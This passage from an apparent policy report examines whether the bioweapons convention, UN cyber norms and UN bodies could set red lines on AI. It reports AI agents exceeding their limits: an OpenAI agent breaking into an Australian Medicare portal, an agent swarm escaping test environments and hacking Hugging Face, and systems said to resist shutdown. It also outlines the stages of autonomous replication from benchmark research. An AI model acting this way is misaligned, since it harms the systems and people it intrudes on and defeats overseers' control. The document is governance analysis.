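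The ninth session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, went better. The chair, Brazil's Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, opened it by pointing to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. By the end, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The figure overstates how much is settled, because states can abandon the agreed paragraphs if the report as a whole fails. On the first day, some delegates had objected in public to wording that their governments had accepted in private.

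The remaining few per cent contains the hardest disputes. One is over transfer controls, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as "deeply contested". Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales that could contribute to a weapon, while importing countries want to challenge those refusals. Another dispute is whether the new bodies would themselves need consensus to act. Because of this dispute, Russia insisted on putting a whole paragraph on scientific advice in brackets, which mark disagreement, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing meeting.

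The tenth and final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that the convention had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance, and that AI and biotechnology were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). The annual meeting of the parties follows from 14 to 16 December and will set the dates for the Tenth Review Conference, to be held in 2027.

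Even a complete success in December would produce little law on AI. One recommendation in the chair's October 2025 draft asks states to develop measures against the deliberate misuse of biology "arising from emerging and converging technologies", taking account of their national circumstances. A government could cite this recommendation to justify either banning dangerous releases or doing almost nothing.

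### The American verification proposal

Donald Trump surprised specialists on 23 September 2025 when he told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had refused to support a verification protocol in 2001, after years of negotiation, and had shown little interest since. Russia called the new proposal "brilliant".

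Many biologists and diplomats doubt that anyone can verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention at all, because the same equipment can make medicines and weapons. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, accepted that AI alone would not solve this problem, but urged diplomats to treat Trump's speech as a political opening, for example by offering AI tools to help poorer countries with biomedical research and their reports under the convention.

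Very little came of the opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that the United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session and instead held a lunchtime side event on 15 December. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The parties' annual meeting, held the same day, lasted only one day because Russia had blocked its agenda. When the ninth session opened in August 2026, the only working paper was from Iran, on another subject. The American delegation later questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

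The proposal was to use AI to check on laboratories. Even if it had worked, it would not have been a red line on AI, because developers would have remained free to release whatever they liked. Its history is still informative about the forum, since a president's personal endorsement and Russian praise were not enough to produce a written plan.

### Four routes, from easiest to hardest

The easiest route is a model national law, because no state can stop others from writing one. A group of governments could draft it with the BWC's support unit and the OPCW, which already publishes model legislation on chemical weapons. The law might make it an offence to release an AI model that the developer knows, or should know from testing, gives serious uplift. It could also require developers to run the tests and report the results, while still letting vaccine researchers use such a model under supervision.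 This would help fill the gap that Schwab and colleagues found, but each legislature can refuse to pass the law, and for now refusals by the United States or China would matter more than all the others combined.

An agreed understanding at a review conference would be harder, but it could settle the dispute between the two readings. In 1996 the BWC's parties agreed that using biological weapons violates Article I, although the article doesn't mention use. In 2027 they could adopt a sentence such as this:

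> The duty to prohibit and prevent under Article IV covers the release of an AI model that its developer knows, or should know from testing, would seriously help someone make a biological weapon.

Any party could block the sentence. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections in recent sessions, and the United States, where most of the developers concerned are based, might object too. Importing countries would also want a promise that governments would not use the sentence to deny them ordinary biological software.

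The CWC's parties could vote on a similar sentence. In 2021 they voted 85 to 10 to adopt an understanding on police use of certain incapacitating chemicals. But the outvoted states can reject such an interpretation. In a 2014 case on the whaling treaty, the International Court of Justice declined to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreement on the treaty's meaning. An understanding on AI adopted despite American or Chinese opposition would have the same weakness.

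A scientific advisory mechanism for the BWC comes next in difficulty because it needs money and staff as well as consensus, although delegates have already agreed on much of the text. The draft of October 2025 provides for a review group open to all parties and a reporting committee of up to 25 experts, which together would meet for ten days a year. In August 2026 delegates agreed that the review group should report every year. The academies' network IAP tested the idea in Trieste in February 2024, when 38 experts from 32 countries discussed AI and called for continuous review of its implications for biology. But under the draft, a review or special conference would choose the broad themes by consensus, so one government could keep AI off the list. Russia's position on consensus is the most visible threat to the mechanism as a whole.

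Amending either treaty would be the hardest route. A CWC amendment fails if a single party votes against it at the amendment conference, and every state that votes for it must ratify it before it takes effect. A BWC amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but only for those that do. The United States or China could not block a BWC amendment, but either could stay out of it, as it could with a separate protocol. A protocol might also take a long time, as the 2001 failure suggests. The current draft would hand verification to another working group, which would report to the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032.

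### Legitimacy without speed

The strongest argument for the conventions is that their rules already bind almost every country. A government that restricted dangerous releases would be carrying out a treaty it ratified decades ago, which is easier to defend at home than a new international scheme. The countries that complain about export-control groups have a vote in both conventions and a veto in the BWC. But a vote does not guarantee equal influence. Many delegations have only one person available in Geneva, and some said privately in August 2026 that they could not follow all the parallel talks.

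The slowness is a serious defect. By August 2026 the working group had spent more than fifty days over nearly four years on a report that would mostly set up further bodies. Models change too quickly for a convention text to name particular ones or set test scores. Negotiators could instead agree on a general duty and leave the threshold to national regulators, who can revise it as models improve.

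Neither convention gives anyone authority over a developer. The OPCW cannot demand to test a model, and the BWC's support unit has no staff who could test one. Member states do have authority over developers, but even if they agreed that the conventions required a ban on release, developers would be free to publish unless American and Chinese law prohibited it.

If states fail to agree in December, they could also move the discussion to another forum. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement. CBW Events reports that individual delegates have begun to wonder about another forum and suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators could discuss scientific advice without having to offer technical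 aid in return. However, it would be a poor forum for a red line on releasing models, because it bans only use in war and does not require states to regulate their companies.

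## AI-enabled cyberattacks and the UN norms on state conduct

For cyberattacks, the UN has a permanent body that every member state can attend and eleven voluntary norms for states, agreed in 2015. The norms are a good basis for a red line on governments that attack with AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves. They are much less useful against a company that releases such an agent or fails to control one, as OpenAI did when its agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026.

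### From expert groups to a permanent body

Russia first brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998. From 2004 the Assembly convened six successive groups of governmental experts. Each had 15 to 25 members and decided by consensus, and two failed to agree on a report. The 2013 group accepted that international law applies in cyberspace, and the 2015 group, with experts from 20 countries, wrote the eleven norms. That December the Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. The next group ended without a report in 2017 because its members disagreed over how the law on self-defence and countermeasures applies to cyberattacks.

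Most governments had no seat in the expert groups. In 2018 the Assembly accepted a Russian proposal for a working group open to every member and an American proposal for another expert group. Both groups reached consensus in 2021, and the experts' report explained each norm in more detail. A second working group held eleven sessions and finished in July 2025. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, says the group's final report noted a need to keep AI systems safe and secure. But the group had no mandate to address AI, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, and it left the norms unchanged.

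The working group's main achievement was to agree on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Its first session, in March 2026, ended without an agreed agenda after Iran and Russia asked for changes to the draft (Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*). In July, states adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027 by consensus. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at that session (namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced*, 2026). Other governments want to put the existing norms into practice first, and the two camps have disagreed about this for twenty years.

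Several speakers raised AI in July, but the session made no decision on it. The next opportunity was the first meeting of the Mechanism's two thematic groups, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. One group deals with security problems and the other with helping countries that lack expertise. The Mechanism's chair also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which could help connect AI governance and cybersecurity.

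Outside experts have less access than this design suggests. Any state can exclude an organisation without giving a reason, and governments blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants. EU Cyber Direct notes that many of the blocked organisations run networks or study attacks, so the diplomats may have trouble finding out what AI agents can do.

### Infrastructure, territory and security flaws

Three of the norms concern critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, although each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. The most important is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. States should also protect their own critical infrastructure and respond when another state asks for help, including help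 to stop an attack coming from their territory.

The restraint does not depend on the technology, so a government that sends an AI agent to shut down a foreign hospital breaks the norm just as it would if its officers did the work by hand. But the word "intentionally" makes the norm hard to apply when an agent does damage that nobody ordered. If a government sends an agent to spy on a ministry, and the agent spreads to a hospital and disables its records, the government can answer that it never intended any damage. The norm does not cover spying, and it arguably does not cover hiding in a power company's network to prepare a later attack, which American agencies accused the Chinese group Volt Typhoon of doing in 2024.

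Under another norm, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts. The experts explained in 2021 that a state that learns of such an act should take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and deal with it, but need not monitor everything on its networks. However, an internationally wrongful act is by definition an act of a state, so on a strict reading the norm doesn't cover a criminal or a company acting for itself.

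"Territory" is also hard to apply to AI. An attacker in one country may use a model from a developer in a second, running on rented servers in a third. The norm does not rank the three governments' responsibilities, although the attacker's government may be the least willing to act. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) identifies model access, cloud computing, hosting and payments as services that authorities could cut off.

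Some governments believe a binding duty underlies this norm. The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. That wording could cover a private attacker. France and Germany accept that the duty applies in cyberspace, but the United States and the United Kingdom have not accepted it as settled law. The American position matters most for AI because many frontier developers are American.

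Under the norm on vulnerabilities, states should encourage responsible reporting of security flaws and share information about remedies. The norm sets no deadline, and governments can still keep flaws secret for their own intelligence work. The *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), published by Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, warns that AI is "compressing the time between the discovery of vulnerabilities and their exploitation". A report that arrives after three months may therefore be much less useful than it would have been in 2015.

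Access to the best tools for finding flaws is uneven too. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company gave the model to selected companies so they could repair their software first, and in June it added 150 organisations in fifteen countries. The norm does not entitle the other governments to earlier access.

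### The Medicare breach

The Australian case began when OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent to study public spending on medicine (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Most of the other details come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

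OpenAI had identified the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. It told the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for public tips. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agent had also reached three other systems. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read personal records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy minor.

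The UN norms on state conduct fit this case poorly because no state appears to have been responsible. OpenAI was doing its own research, and the public record contains no sign that the American government directed or adopted what the agent did.

| Norm | When it applies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Do not damage critical infrastructure | A state causes damage intentionally or knowingly supports it | A private company's agent copied files, with no known damage to a service |
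| Do not allow wrongful acts from your territory | A host government knows of a state's wrongful act | No state acted, and OpenAI itself did not notice for weeks |
| Respond to requests for help | The victim state asks | Australia did not know until long after the breach |
| Encourage reporting of flaws | Someone finds a flaw | OpenAI reported the flaw 83 days after its agent had used it |

The reporting norm comes closest to covering this case, but its drafters had in mind researchers who find flaws, whereas OpenAI's own agent had exploited this one. The United States could also comply with the norm just by encouraging companies to report flaws, whether or not OpenAI reported this one promptly.

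The answer on responsibility would change if a government ran the agent. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes an incident involving the UK's AI Security Institute, which had given agents internet access and switched off protective filters to measure their full ability. The software-hosting company GitHub reportedly confirmed a breach of its terms. The institute is part of the British government, so its conduct legally counts as the UK's. It is less certain whether that conduct was wrongful. Since 2018 Britain has argued that international law contains no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace.

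International lawyers knew about a related gap before AI agents existed. Walton's *Duties Owed* proposed making states liable for cross-border harm from low-intensity cyberattacks they sponsor. That liability would do little for Australia, which suffered hardly any measurable harm from an attack that no state sponsored. Australia would gain more from a rule barring American developers from running such agents on the open internet without effective controls, and from a duty to notify victims within days.

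Australia has started to write its own rules. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including that it consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents and an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce standards on every frontier company that wants to operate in the country, but that it is unclear whether the breach violated any existing Australian law. OpenAI has a reason to comply because it wants Australian customers. A small, poor country would have less leverage, which is a reason to want an international rule.

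### Whether the norms have restrained states

The General Assembly endorsed the norms, which Russia had helped to write, on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence for both that attack and the NotPetya attack of 2017. NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that American officials put at about $10 billion. According to the European Union and its allies, Russia also disabled Viasat's satellite internet service an hour before invading Ukraine in February 2022.

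Supporters of the norms reply that a broken rule can still justify a penalty. After Iran attacked Albanian government systems in 2022, the White House cited the norm on critical infrastructure, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry two days later. The EU first used its cyber sanctions in July 2020, against six people and three organisations, including the Russian unit it held responsible for NotPetya. The norms make such joint accusations easier because the accused state has accepted the same rules.

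The reply shows that the norms are useful, but not that they deter anyone. Governments impose sanctions under their own laws and could have done so without the norms. The Viasat attack came 19 months after the EU first sanctioned Russian intelligence. The norms may still have prevented some attacks, since those that governments considered and rejected leave no public record. Lawfare notes that the catastrophic cyberattacks predicted since the early web have not happened, but fear of retaliation could explain that as well as the norms could.

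A bilateral promise has a slightly better record. In 2015 China agreed with the United States not to steal trade secrets through hacking, under an explicit threat of American sanctions. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply by 2016. But the fall began about a year before the agreement, and the United States later accused China of resuming the thefts.

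AI makes it harder to support accusations that a state carried out a cyberattack. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the group only because the attack ran on Anthropic's platform. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no record of the attack with the model's developer.

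### What a cyber red line has to define

The 2025 campaign also shows why "autonomous" needs a careful definition. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but people directed the operation, so a ban on "fully autonomous" attacks would not have covered it. No military would accept a ban on any AI help, because it would cover even a soldier who asks a chatbot to correct a script. A more useful test is probably whether a person approves each new target.

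A threshold based on ability would quickly become outdated. Just Security reports that the security firm Irregular found frontier models scoring near zero on expert-level hacking tests until mid-2025 and reaching 60 per cent by late autumn. Mythos Preview later scored 73 per cent on expert-level challenges set by the UK's AI Security Institute. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, but it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Regulators would therefore call the same model dangerous or acceptable depending on which test they chose.

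A threshold at Mythos Preview's level may also come too late. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so one with similar ability could have appeared around October or November 2026. Defenders also need this ability, since the engineers who repair flaws can use the same models as attackers to find them.

### Two draft red lines

Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to call for red lines on autonomous operations against civilian infrastructure, hospitals and nuclear command systems. A text for governments could read:

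> No state will use, authorise or knowingly support an AI agent that selects new targets without a person's approval in an operation against another country. A state that uses an agent is responsible for everything the agent does, including acts that nobody ordered.

The second sentence would stop governments from using the word "intentionally" as an excuse. The draft would have to supplement the existing norm on infrastructure. Otherwise, a government might argue that attacking a hospital is acceptable if an officer approved it.

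A text for developers is harder to write:

> No developer will publish the weights of an AI agent that can break into a defended network without human help, or run such an agent on the open internet without controls that restrict it to authorised systems.

A ban on every form of release would be simpler, but it would forbid the safeguarded models that defenders already use. The draft therefore forbids publication outright and allows online operation only with controls, which brings back some of the risk management that a red line is supposed to avoid. It covers online operation because of the Medicare case. OpenAI had never released that agent, so a ban limited to releases would not have applied. Even this draft might not have covered the case, because an agent can get into a weakly protected portal without being able to enter a defended network.

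| | State use | Developers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct must change | Every government that conducts cyber operations | The few companies able to build such agents, for now |
| Effect of one violator | More attacks, but others' restraint still helps | Published weights reach everyone |
| Signs of a breach | Visible damage, but rarely proof of who approved it | Publication is obvious; a badly controlled internal agent is not |
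| Best starting text | The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure | National laws on model release |
| Best forum | The Global Mechanism | The states that host the developers |

The Global Mechanism is a suitable forum for the first draft because many states can cross that line, and AI will probably enable more to do so by letting governments with few skilled hackers run serious operations. States could adopt the draft as an agreed reading of the existing norms, which would let Russia and the West postpone their argument about a treaty. But any member can block it, and US policy is moving the other way. The March 2026 US cyber strategy treats offensive operations as a more routine tool and promotes AI agents for disruption as well as defence. If consensus fails, a coalition could still adopt the text and cite it in joint accusations. The Trump-Xi understanding on human involvement in military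 operations could also provide an opening if both sides agree that it covers cyber operations.

The Mechanism would be a poor forum for the second draft. Under the 2015 norms, states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools, but a general-purpose model is not clearly a malicious tool. Few of the Mechanism's members host a frontier developer, and its plenary meets only once a year. The United States and China could legislate much sooner, and each could require its companies to notify foreign victims.

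### The cybercrime convention and the Pall Mall Process

Two newer instruments deal with people and companies more directly. The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian proposal, which the General Assembly approved in 2019 by 79 votes to 60 despite American and European opposition. The Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024. More than 60 states, including China and Russia but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

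The convention requires states to criminalise unauthorised access to computers and to help each other with evidence and extradition. These rules are well suited to prosecuting attackers such as the hacktivists who, Lawfare reports, used Claude to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. They would be hard to apply to the Medicare breach, because unauthorised access is an offence only when it is intentional. The convention's ban on hacking tools covers only tools designed or adapted mainly for crime and supplied with criminal intent, so it would rarely apply to a developer that publishes a general-purpose model.

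A later protocol could add an offence of recklessly releasing an attack agent, and the Assembly has already provided for talks on further offences. But the convention must have 60 parties before they can adopt a protocol, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies also fear that governments will use the convention for surveillance or to prosecute security researchers. A loosely worded offence could cover people who test whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks.

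The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, concerns companies that sell spyware and other hacking tools. More than twenty governments supported its April 2025 code of practice, a political commitment to regulate the trade and to buy and use such tools responsibly. Companies and researchers take part in the talks, which is an advantage over the Mechanism, but China and Russia have not joined.

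This market may be about to grow. The blog post *Weekly Wire 5* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration authorised vetted private companies to hack foreign criminal networks. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect that contractors may be among the first to adopt offensive agents, which would make it harder to tell a state's operation from a company's. The Pall Mall governments could respond by stating that their code covers any AI agent that a company builds or modifies for intrusion, and by refusing to buy agents that choose targets without a person's approval. That would cover products sold for hacking, but a developer that publishes a general-purpose model with the same abilities would still answer only to its own government.

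## Superintelligence and autonomous replication limits in UN bodies

A superintelligence, or an AI system that copied itself from server to server, could harm every country, so people who want to ban such systems often look to the UN, where every country has a seat. UN bodies did more about AI in 2026 than in any earlier year, but none began negotiating either ban, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, opposes having them do so. For now, UN bodies are a poor forum for these bans, but they could still help in narrower ways, mainly by examining incidents and getting governments to shut down rogue copies on their territory.

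### Why these limits seem to need every country

Part of the argument is about fairness. If a company in California lost control of an AI system, people in Zambia could suffer, although nobody had asked them whether the company should build it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly complained to the Security Council on 24 November that most states have had little say in the technologies that will shape their futures, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

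A company that faced a ban at home might also move development by building its next data centre in a country that had not joined, much as shipowners register vessels where the rules are loosest. This would be difficult today. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A developer that left both countries would have to find an enormous number of chips elsewhere. But developers keep finding cheaper ways to train a model of a given ability, so more countries will be able to host such work.

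The last argument is that governments can punish a violator more easily when almost everyone has accepted the rule. In North Korea's case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's near-universal membership helped only while the great powers agreed. China and Russia voted for UN sanctions against North Korea, a neighbour they usually protected, after its first nuclear test in 2006. But both vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the experts who monitored the existing ones.

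These arguments apply differently to the two red lines. With current methods, a developer would probably need a huge data centre to build a superintelligence, so a ban has to restrain only the few states that have one or could soon get one. Few developers can build a system capable of autonomous replication, but once such a system escaped, its copies could run on rented servers almost anywhere, and one uncooperative country might be enough to keep it running. A small group of states could therefore agree not to build or release these systems, but finding and stopping escaped copies would require nearly every country to cooperate.

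### What each body can do

| Body | Who takes part | What it could do about these red lines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 member states | Declare a prohibition, open treaty talks or adopt a treaty text | Its resolutions are recommendations |
| Security Council | 15 states | Order every state to outlaw a system | Any of the P5 can veto the order |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All member states, with companies, researchers and campaigners | Discuss limits and look for common ground | It meets for at most two days a year |
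| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assess the evidence on risks and incidents | It may not recommend policy |
| Human Rights Council | 47 elected states | Appoint investigators and explain what human rights law requires | Its resolutions bind nobody, and the United States has withdrawn |

The Security Council decides for itself what threatens international peace, so it can act on more than wars. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat. It can also require states to legislate, as it did in 2004 when Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, ordered every state to pass specific laws. The Council could likewise require laws on self-replicating AI, provided that none of its five permanent members vetoed the resolution.

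The General Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its members can write that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of system, but not that governments should ban it. The resolution also restricts both bodies to non-military AI. A ban on superintelligence that exempted defence ministries would be close to worthless, so neither body could write an adequate one under its current mandate.

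An early draft of the terms provided for an Assembly resolution on AI governance, and a later one for a negotiated declaration, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only consult governments on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. The negotiators removed the step most likely to have produced a text on limits.

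The best-known intervention at the Human Rights Council was the 7 September speech in which Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for red lines. He also called for independent verification and said he would write to AI companies asking them to reduce the risks immediately. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he asked for common limits from the governments that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains, a much smaller group than the UN's membership.

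### The Geneva dialogue and the Hugging Face incident

The Panel's first difficulty was political opposition to its membership. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against, according to the United Nations. Developing countries had hoped to avoid a vote.

The Panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July. "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," the Panel wrote, as quoted by Rudaw, and it said some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Le Poidevin reports for Reuters that the Panel described a dilemma for governments, which need solid evidence to regulate AI well but cannot get it as fast as the technology changes. The dilemma is worst for superintelligence, because only a working example would prove conclusively that someone can build it.

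All 193 member states could then discuss the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computers, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues held a private discussion of the summer's summits. Some participants welcomed the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the Geneva talks abstract.

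The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first, and the Assembly has not yet authorised a third. The Panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, agents will be able to handle tasks about three to six times as long by the second session as they could at the first.

That month, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of the company's test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Panel described the incident in a brief on AI agents in September, as the new General Assembly session opened, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The brief came about two months after the incident, which is fast for a UN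 body.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares the incident with a list of warning signs for loss of control and finds at least two. The agents acquired resources without permission, since they had no legitimate reason to reach the open internet, let alone Hugging Face's servers. They also showed goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues what it learned in training in a way its developers never wanted. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the model's behaviour, but METR has stressed that its short review covers specific questions and is not a full investigation.

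No UN body could have ordered one. The Panel can synthesise existing research, but it cannot make a company hand over its logs. The incident also exposes a weakness in a ban that covers only replication. If the agents escaped, cooperated and broke into another organisation without copying their own weights, they would not have violated such a ban, even though they did much of what people fear from a self-replicating system.

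### The Security Council in September

AI then dominated the General Assembly's annual debate. The Assembly's president counted 128 delegations that raised it, up from 5 delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights.

On 23 September, during that debate, France, as president of the Security Council, convened ministers to discuss the risks of frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach on the same day.

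Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the Center on International Cooperation, China took the opposite position. China has also been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in July and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Beijing risks little by supporting UN rules that Washington is likely to block, so its position in the Council is weak evidence that it would accept limits on Chinese developers.

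The French argument works better for weapons uplift than for the two red lines here. A superintelligence is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and a self-copying system need not help anyone make one. The Ebola precedent shows that the Council could still call either a threat to peace, but the P5 do not agree on doing so.

### Bridgetown and the Russian draft

Two months later, Barbados hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres made his 23 November call for a framework within a year. The framework would include every country, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Xinhua reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

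The other demands at Bridgetown resembled those that governments had made in Geneva. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and the summit's Call to Action urged more investment in developing countries' AI capacity. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said participants had also asked for support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which was the closest the summit came to a red line.

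Guterres elaborated in the Security Council the next day, calling for common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods of checking risks and whatever safeguards those risks require. These measures would manage risks rather than prohibit systems, although a baseline could in time become a prohibition. The one-year deadline also looks difficult to meet, because the Dialogue's co-chairs are mandated only to hold consultations and Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. His successor will have to persuade governments to do the work.

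Governments were meanwhile arguing about who should coordinate it. The General Assembly's Second Committee approved the Russian draft by 79 votes to 57 on 24 November, New York time. The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI and supports the Panel and the Dialogue. It also calls for transferring technology to poorer countries and strengthening "digital sovereignty", a state's control over its own data and systems.

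Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft with Russia, according to Kommersant. A much broader group of countries supported it, and the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva names Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among them.

The United States objected that the draft favoured certain technologies, according to EconoTimes, and the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that some negotiators had complained of too much attention to open-source AI. Others had accused Russia of creating a parallel negotiation and quoting selectively from the Dialogue's summary. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his delegation had removed the most problematic passages. Britain said the vote itself proved that the text lacked consensus, and the European Union thought the text prejudged the review of the Global Digital Compact. Even Mexico, which voted in favour,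 asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue.

The argument was about who runs the UN's discussion of AI and what developing countries gain from it, so the result does not show whether governments support red lines. A government could oppose the Russian draft and favour a ban on self-replicating systems, or the reverse.

### Defining autonomous replication

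Computers routinely copy AI models. When more people use a chatbot, the company's software automatically starts copies on additional servers, and an AI agent may hand part of its job to other instances of the same model. A ban on all self-copying would shut down ordinary services, so the definition has to depend on whether the copying is authorized.

Drafters would then have to decide whose permission counts. The IDAIS scientists' line requires explicit human approval, but a criminal who tells a stolen model to spread has approved the copying too. They would also need to say what counts as a copy, because a system might train a slightly different successor, or leave its weights where they are and pay for access to them under a false name. A workable text might read:

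> No AI system may copy itself, create a modified version of itself or obtain computing power to keep itself running without approval from both the person responsible for it and the owner of the computers. No developer may release a system that, in agreed tests, does any of these things without approval. Every state will help shut down such systems on its territory.

A limit on autonomous replication depends on tests, which already exist. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides replication into four parts: obtaining money and computers, extracting the model's weights, installing them on a new machine and keeping the copy running. It contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of those groups. Models still struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that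 lasted.

Whether AI models have crossed the line on autonomous replication depends heavily on the definition. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had already crossed it by copying themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. But those copies ran on the same machine as the originals, and the models did not have to steal anything or pay for a server. Developers broke the rule two years ago under the Fudan definition. If the definition instead requires a lasting copy on someone else's computer, the models in the British tests fell short, although today's models are far more capable.

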